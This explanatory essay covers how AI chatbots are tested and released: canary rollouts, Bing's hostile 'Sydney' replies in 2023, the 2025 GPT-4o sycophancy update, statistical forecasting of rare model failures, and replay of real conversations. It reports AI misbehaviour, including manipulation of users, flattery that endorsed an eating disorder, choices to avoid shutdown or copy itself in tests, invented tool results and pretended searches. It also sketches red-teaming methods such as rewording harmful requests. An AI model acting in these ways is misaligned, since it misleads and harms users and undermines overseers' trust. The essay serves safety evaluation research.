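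Measuring failures is harder too. Servers log crashes automatically, but bad advice reaches the user as a successful response, so someone has to judge its content. Suppose the service with a million requests an hour is a chatbot, and its new version gives dangerous advice once per 100,000 responses. Reviewers who read 1% of the canary's 10,000 responses would have a 0.1% chance of seeing one that was dangerous. An automated grader could check every response, but if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false flags for each real case. User ratings are easier to collect, but they can favour a harmful change, as they did in OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o in 2025.

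Engineers can sometimes test a new version without exposing users to it, by sending it a copy of live traffic and discarding its responses while the old version answers the users. This suits single answers from a chatbot, because reviewers can compare the two versions before anyone relies on the new one. It suits long conversations less well, because what a user writes next depends on the answer they have just read. With an agent that acts on the user's behalf, a copied request might send a second email or place a second order unless the developer blocks those actions. Google similarly warns that artificial test traffic in a billing system could end up charging real customers.

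Rolling back an AI system restores the earlier version but may not undo the harm. A user whose request fails can usually try again, but a rollback doesn't help someone who has already acted on bad medical advice or been hit by a car. Google notes that its calculation of what a canary puts at risk covers only availability and leaves out incidents such as data leaks. A canary still reduces the number of people exposed to such harms. But a company that would accept ten failed requests to find a fault could not reasonably accept ten collisions, so it needs more evidence before starting a canary when the potential harm is more serious.

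A canary has to run longer to catch harms that appear slowly. For systems that process long jobs, such as video encoding, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes. By that rule, a canary for an assistant that monitors a monthly internet bill would have to run for at least a month.

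## Chatbot updates sent to millions: Bing in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

Microsoft's Bing chatbot and OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o both behaved badly with a very large number of users. In each case, a few people had noticed something wrong before the wide release, while ordinary users gave favourable ratings.

### Bing's long conversations

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, as a limited preview with a waiting list. It planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks (Microsoft, 2023). In March, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023).

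Some users soon received hostile or manipulative replies. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) describes two cases. The chatbot repeatedly insulted an Associated Press reporter's looks, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In messages to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it called itself Sydney, professed its love for him and insisted that he did not love his spouse.

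Microsoft reviewed the preview on February 15 in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Users had given 71% of the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up. But in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or reply in a tone Microsoft had not intended. Some conversations had lasted two hours. The company suggested that long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use a search tool for "social entertainment", though it presented this as good news about demand.

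Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi told NPR that there were "a handful" of bad conversations among the testers, who by then numbered a million. That comparison makes the fault look rarer than it was, because most testers never talked to the chatbot long enough to trigger it. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* put the share of conversations with 50 or more messages at about 1%. If each of a million testers had held one conversation, about 10,000 conversations would have been that long. The published examples also give only a minimum count of the conversations that went wrong.

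On February 17 Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, the company acknowledged that its internal testing would not typically include long conversations, and said that finding unusual uses was the purpose of a public preview.

The limits quickly stopped the bad replies by preventing the long conversations that produced them, but they also stopped Microsoft from learning more about such conversations. Mehdi reported in *The New Bing and Edge – Progress from Our First Month* that users had held more than 45 million chats by early March, at roughly three per session. Because the limits were in place for most of the first month, these chats contained very little evidence about long conversations. In May, Microsoft dropped the waiting list.

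### The complaints from India

A much smaller public test had already produced the same kind of complaint. Microsoft began testing a chat feature called Sydney in India in late 2020. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a post that a user in India made on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022, twelve weeks before the company reviewed the preview. The user said that Sydney became rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia, and that when the user threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen or care. Mollman could not confirm that the messages were authentic, but they closely resemble those that Roose and others later received.

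Semafor reports that another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the chatbot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied on the forum did not seem to know what the complaints were about. Ben Schmidt of the mapping company Nomic drew attention to the thread in February. The forum has since gone offline, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

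Accounts differ on whether Microsoft knew about Sydney's aggressive replies before launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its web services, wrote that Sydney had operated in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Bloomberg (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies of the kind users described in November. In a statement quoted by Bloomberg, Microsoft said more vaguely that the earlier tests had "helped to inform" the new product. Microsoft either overlooked the complaints or launched before fixing the problem.

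The complaints would be stronger evidence if they concerned the model that Microsoft was about to launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. He had heard that the board learned of the test through reports of strange behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider release. A Microsoft spokesman told the New York Times that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, according to the newspaper's article in the NZ Herald. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) says that Microsoft later confirmed, after a New Yorker investigation, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The November post may still have concerned an older model, since Microsoft ran more than one in India.

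OpenAI had also warned Microsoft before the launch that the chatbot could give inaccurate or bizarre replies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said after Roose's conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right about laboratories, but the Indian test had already revealed this fault, so finding it did not require a million testers. The delay was in getting reports from a support forum to the people deciding on the launch.

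### How OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering

GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT in May 2024, and OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. The April 2025 update made the model much more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a fuller one on May 2.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. In April OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI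 believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher overall as long as ratings make up less than 40% of the total. If ratings start at zero and three changes each add 15 percentage points to their weight, the honest reply still scores higher after any two changes. After all three, ratings make up 45% and the flattering reply scores higher, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

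OpenAI tested the combined update with offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results were generally good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might try to cause and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

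The company then ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users. It looked at their ratings, their preferences when they saw two answers side by side, and how they used the product. They seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against the favourable test results, and it decided to launch the update.

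OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and it reached all users on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Complaints about flattery followed, and some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

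By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the update was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the problem, but every user already had the update by then. If it had kept the update at 1% of users over the weekend, about 5 million weekly users would have been exposed instead of up to 500 million. But it might not have recognised the problem from that group, since users in the A/B tests had not raised concerns. OpenAI had not announced the update, so someone who received an unusually flattering reply had little reason to think anything had changed. After the full release, people could compare examples in public and see a pattern. The wide release probably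 helped in that respect, but OpenAI could have got much of the same benefit by telling a small group what to look for.

OpenAI's promised changes include something similar, an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback before some launches. It also promised:

- to add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- to let concerns about behaviour, such as deception or personality, block a launch even when the A/B tests look good;
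- to give more weight to what expert testers notice;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The second promise addresses what went wrong most directly, because better tests for sycophancy would not catch the next unexpected behaviour. It is also the hardest to keep, since expert testers may feel that something is slightly off about many good updates too, and a company that blocks all of them will release very little.

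### When users approve of the harm

A rating records whether the user liked a reply at the time. This is usually useful, because a thumbs-down tends to mean something went wrong. But someone who asks about quitting a job on impulse may enjoy being told the idea is brave and give the reply a thumbs-up, and the test then counts a harmful reply as a success.

More ratings do not correct this error. Suppose 70% of the ratings for the old version are positive, compared with 71% for a more flattering one. With 1,000 ratings for each version, chance alone typically moves the difference by about two percentage points, so the developer could not tell which version users prefer. With a million ratings each, chance moves it by less than a tenth of a point, and the developer can be almost certain that users prefer the flattering version, though this preference does not mean that the version is better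 for them.

Ratings can also hide harm that users recognise. If flattery raised approval from 70% to 72% in ordinary conversations, but one conversation in 1,000 went badly wrong and always got a thumbs-down, overall approval would still rise to 71.9%. Bing's approval in its first week was 71%. If 1% of the rated answers had been hostile and users had rejected every one, removing them would have raised that figure by less than a percentage point. A developer can find such harm by reading the conversations with bad ratings, but ratings don't help find harmful answers that users liked.

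Another weakness of OpenAI's A/B tests was that they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update used in training. A model trained to earn positive ratings is likely to earn more of them whether or not its answers have improved, so the tests provided little independent evidence. The expert testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

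In its first account, OpenAI said the update went wrong because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Someone who gives comforting advice a thumbs-up may regret following it a month later, and will probably not go back to change the rating. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would help with advice that people come to regret, but less with growing dependence on the chatbot, because a dependent user may stay satisfied for years.

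### Small shares of 800 million people

OpenAI concluded from the episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the shares of users, given below, who might be in serious difficulty. City AM's *ChatGPT* puts the first group at about 560,000 people a week, which corresponds to a total of 800 million weekly users. The other numbers of people are calculated from the same total.

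| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million | Related messages as a share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so their numbers cannot be added together. The share of messages about suicide is defined more broadly than the share of users, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates had not changed, about 630,000 of those users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

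These are rough estimates, and OpenAI warns that they could change materially as its methods improve. Because the signs are so rare, false alarms could make up much of the count. If 0.05% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.03% of everyone else, it would flag 0.07% of users, the same share that OpenAI reports. Of the 560,000 people flagged, about 240,000 would not have the signs, and the detector would miss another 80,000 people who did. The detector also relies on what people type, so it cannot count users who never mention their symptoms.

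A weekly figure does not give the number of people affected in a year either. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. This uncertainty makes it hard to compare OpenAI's figures with ordinary statistics on mental illness.

The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. Some people in any group of 800 million will be psychotic or suicidal, and people in distress may seek out a chatbot because it is available at night and costs little. ChatGPT may help some of them and make others worse. The estimates show how many vulnerable people an update can reach. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include only about 70 who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and even severe harm to all of them would barely change the average rating.

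A much larger test that counted those signs instead of approval could measure whether an update makes things worse. If OpenAI randomly assigned users to two versions, it would need about 2.4 million people on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.077% in one week, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. That is well under 1% of its users. If the detector produced as many false positives as in the example above, detecting a 10% rise in genuine cases would take about 7 million people per version.

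OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of replies that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It gave no starting rate for ordinary use, so the number of poor replies that remain is unknown. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had been getting such a reply each week, a 65% cut would reduce their number from 120,000 to 42,000.

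The results from prepared tests look even better. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the new model complied with OpenAI's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for its predecessor. However, OpenAI explains in an addendum on GPT-5 that it built these tests around cases its existing models were handling poorly, so the old model's low score partly reflects how the company chose the questions. Clinicians also agreed on whether a reply was good only 71% to 77% of the time.

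### Harms that build up over many conversations

Bing's fault appeared after about 15 questions, but some of the risks OpenAI has described appear only across several conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a user who shows subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and makes a related request in another. The request looks ordinary to anyone who has not seen the first conversation, so reviewers who read single replies could miss the danger no matter how many they read.

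OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In the company's internal tests of suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 50% when the risk emerged within one long conversation and by 39% when it emerged across several. For threats to other people, they improved by 16% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Because the tests measure replies to simulated cases, they do not show whether real users came to less harm.

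Lawsuits are another source of evidence, but they take even longer to produce it. By February 2026 a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. OpenAI responded that initial filings often leave out much of a complex situation. The cases may eventually produce detailed records of how individual users' conversations developed over months, which aggregate estimates cannot provide. But people who sue are not a representative sample, so even a series of proven cases would not show how common such harm is.

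OpenAI also uses reasoning models to look for unknown problems by examining users' reactions to ChatGPT, as Sheahan (2026) describes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. Sheahan argues that some failures will inevitably emerge only in real use. This method should work well when a user objects that an answer is wrong, but it is likely to work less well for flattery or emotional dependence, because the user may respond with thanks.

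### Testing the next update on old conversations

OpenAI can now test a new model on realistic conversations before releasing it. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader judges the replies by written criteria, so a reply does not pass merely because a user would have liked it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts made this way of how often a model would misbehave were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release.

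The method does not reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. This is a serious limit for mental health, because only about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model mishandled 5% of those, the failure would occur only once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI could get more evidence by replaying only conversations that show such signs, but it would then depend on its detector to find them.

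Slow harms are harder to test this way, for the same reason that copied live traffic works poorly for long conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that replacing a single reply may not capture how the user and the model adapt to each other over many turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But those forecasts concerned misbehaviour that a grader could recognise in the latest reply, and a gradual change in the user may never be visible in one reply.

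OpenAI has also developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These can show whether a model's answers get worse as a conversation goes on, a problem that Microsoft's internal testing missed in 2023. They are less suited to showing whether a person comes to rely on a chatbot over several months, because a simulated user has no work or relationships that might suffer as a result.

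To measure that, a developer would have to follow real users for months and compare users of different versions. Frequent updates make this difficult. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, or about one every ten weeks, so a user who became dependent over six months would have used two or three versions. OpenAI could tell which version was responsible only if it kept some users on the old one throughout.

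## Forecasting rare model failures from small tests

If a chatbot answers 1,000 test queries without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as three per 1,000, by the rule of three. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close each query comes to producing a failure, then uses the queries that come closest to forecast the risk from up to 900 times as many queries.

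### Measuring near misses

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The query's elicitation probability is the chance that any one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be well above zero even for a query that looks safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

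Jones and colleagues define three measures of the risk from n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- worst-query risk, the highest of these probabilities;
- behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%;
- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad reply if people send each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The three measures can differ widely. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query exceeds the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Worst-query risk matters most to a developer worried about a prompt that reliably breaks the model, while aggregate risk matters most when a single bad reply could be catastrophic.

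### Extending the line

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Riskier queries have higher scores. The score can take any value, so a forecast that extends a line of scores never implies a probability above 100%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

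log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives this assumption some support. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel, produces such a line. Jones and colleagues argue that language models follow the Gumbel pattern by drawing an analogy with the regular way models improve during training. They then test this on data but do not prove it.

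To find a and b, they rank the test queries by score and fit a line to the ten highest. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Putting this into the line gives:

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The last step in the paper has log n − b, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) build on the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and use the plus sign.

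A simple example uses a line through two points instead of ten. The riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. This tenfold increase in queries lowers −log p from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If ψ follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase lowers −log p by a third of its remaining value.

| Queries | −log p for the riskiest | ψ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
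|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Here a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5. With the printed minus sign, the same values would give 99.6% for 100,000 queries instead of 1.7%. If people sent all 100,000 queries once each, the line would imply a total risk of roughly 10%, because many queries just below the riskiest one also contribute.

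### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers measured the probability that each of four models would respond to a query with a particular harmful sentence. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, before they were trained as assistants. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

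A second experiment was about misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt instead of the user query, using about 100,000 versions that gave the model roles such as medical or sales assistant.

For comparison, they made forecasts from a log-normal baseline. It fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table shows the paper's average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

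| Forecast | Typical error of the straight-line method | Typical error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
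| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

The straight-line forecasts beat the baseline throughout, but their average error of 50-fold is still large. For dangerous information, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the 50-fold average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the typical error from about 100-fold with 100 queries to about 22-fold with 1,000.

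Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method tends to overestimate because it assumes that about one query in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores, when the average (on a logarithmic scale) is only about one in 1,780. The line therefore exaggerates how fast risk rises with the number of queries.

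The probability of one fixed sentence is quick to calculate, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies per query and checking each for a key term. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. Testing 1,000 queries this way takes at least 100,000 replies. That is ten times as many as the largest deployment in the experiment would have produced if each user had asked once, but no user sees the test replies.

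Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of replies needed. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect replies from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times more likely in the altered version counts as one thousandth of a reply. In their tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can use it only on open models.

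Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to decide whether a cheap model should write many attack prompts or an expensive model should write fewer, better ones. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### When the riskiest queries are missing from the test

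A line through ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test. In the worked example, if the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had a probability of one in 1,000, ten times higher than before, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 1.7% to 18%. If its probability were ten times lower than the original, the forecast would fall to 0.03%. Fitting ten points reduces these swings but does not remove them, and they grow as the forecast extrapolates further. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they tested it only up to 90,000 for worst-query risk and, by reusing queries, 500,000 for aggregate risk.

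A test can also miss a whole category of dangerous queries. If one query in 10,000 belongs to such a category, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 later queries will contain about ten. The line then describes only the safer queries, and the forecast may be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues had generated the queries for each topic from a single set of instructions, which probably made them more uniform than real users' queries.

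Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that forecasts of their failures are more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by failing more often. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast error fell by almost 90% while the highest probability of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%.

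Attackers pose a harder problem because they change their queries in response to the model. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the best of 25 rewordings raised that to 19%. An attacker who finds such a wording can share it, and if 1,000 people then use it, about 190 will get a harmful answer. A forecast doesn't account for such attacks if it treats later queries as random draws from the same source as the test queries.

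Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among unseen queries, with good results, but this was an easy test. The unseen set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set. They also split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably appeared in both sets.

### Finding realistic examples

Even an accurate forecast of how often a model will fail does not show engineers what the failures will look like, which they need to know to fix them. They can prompt a model to misbehave, but the result may not resemble how it misbehaves without being asked to. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing methods produce realistic examples in *PosteriorBench*. They used a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million replies to each of 20 ordinary prompts, then searched the resulting billion for simple behaviours such as swearing or switching to Chinese.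 This gave them real examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000 replies.

They then scored each method on how much compute it used, how much of the range of genuine examples it covered, and how realistic its own examples were. No method did well on all three. Prompting and steering (altering the model's internal activity, as Angell and colleagues do) stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs, when their results were still far from the genuine examples. Training the model on genuine examples overtook them only after about a million runs, and none of the more elaborate training methods did better with the same compute.

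One task was to find replies in which the model swears while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged", which it does about once in 18,000 attempts. A swearing reply from the prompted model was typically tens of billions of times more likely to come from that model than from the original model when it swears unprompted. With training, this ratio was only about 70, but training took 3.7 million model runs. The same number of ordinary replies would have contained about 200 genuine examples.

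Prompting and steering did no better on two models with around 30 billion parameters. Results were worse for behaviours that take judgement to recognise, including encouragement of suicide. For now, the surest way to get realistic examples is to generate very many replies, which takes a lot of compute but harms nobody if done before release.

These methods also all need someone to define the behaviour first. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) instead used automated techniques in *WeirdChat* to search for odd behaviour of any kind, and elicited more than 1,300 patterns in simulated conversations. They point out that such behaviours often appear only after widespread use. A simulated search can find failures nobody had thought to define, but it doesn't show how often real users will encounter them.

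### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's replay method, a new model rewrites the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. This gives a better idea of how often failures occur because real users wrote the queries. Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in seven.

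Replay did less well against the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. The table shows rates for five of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
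| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting facts it has indicated are untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, replay predicted a threefold rise that the no-change assumption would have missed. In the last row, its forecast was 21 times too low. Replay also predicted a slight fall in replies that encourage emotional reliance, but these replies became two and a half times as common. A developer relying on that forecast would have been reassured about one of the harms that users are least likely to report.

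Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation differed from the live service, not because users had changed what they asked. Williams and colleagues suspect that the software they used to generate replies caused the difference, and say they have since fixed the problem. If the simulation had matched the live service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The GPT-5.4 figures also come from predictions that the team revised after the model's release but before looking at the results. The team had improved its simulation since registering its first predictions in March 2026. Those first predictions did not significantly beat either OpenAI's usual test or the no-change assumption.

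Models also rarely recognise replay as a test, which is an advantage over prepared tests because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost all of the traditional tests.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Their actions during a replay could also do real harm. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the second model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool use, another model could do no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones.

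Outsiders who lack OpenAI's private conversations can replay public ones instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates of misbehaviour. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which the old conversations hardly cover.

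### How much public exposure these methods can replace

Replay can largely replace a canary release for finding common faults in familiar uses. A fault that affects one reply in 1,000 would appear about 100 times in 100,000 replayed conversations, without reaching any users. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was probably common enough to find this way, if someone had told the grader to look for it.

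At a billion messages a day, a failure just below replay's limit of one in 200,000 would still occur up to 5,000 times a day. Extreme-value forecasts may predict rarer failures, but only for behaviours that someone has defined and queries like those in the test. OpenAI says replay complements, but does not replace, deliberate attacks on the model and targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

Replay also depends on earlier public use. A developer launching a new kind of product has no conversations to replay, and a more capable model may lead people to ask for things they never asked of the old one. People have to use the model in these new ways before the developer can replay their conversations, but this doesn't require releasing it to millions of people at once.

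Forecasts could help a developer decide how many users to admit at each stage of a rollout. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts during deployment, using the highest elicitation probability so far to measure how close the model has come to failing. A developer could use the first 10,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of the next 100,000 will be, and admit more users only if the forecast holds. If the worst query is much riskier than predicted, the developer has a reason to pause even if no user has yet received a harmful reply.

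## Restricted access to frontier models: from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible English, but published only the smallest of four versions. It feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

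In the meantime, OpenAI gave some outside researchers early access. Those at Cornell University asked people how credible the model's text seemed. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The Cornell result was the better argument for releasing the full model, because it measured how much that model would add to what anyone could already do. The lack of observed misuse was weaker evidence, since people who generate spam rarely disclose it. OpenAI did not fully control the timetable, because in August two computer science graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model.

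### Gradual release and the pressure to hurry

OpenAI later made gradual release a general policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that a developer learns most by releasing systems carefully and improving them as it comes to understand their abilities and risks. The company has also argued that gradual release benefits society, because people and institutions adjust more easily to a series of small advances than to one large one.

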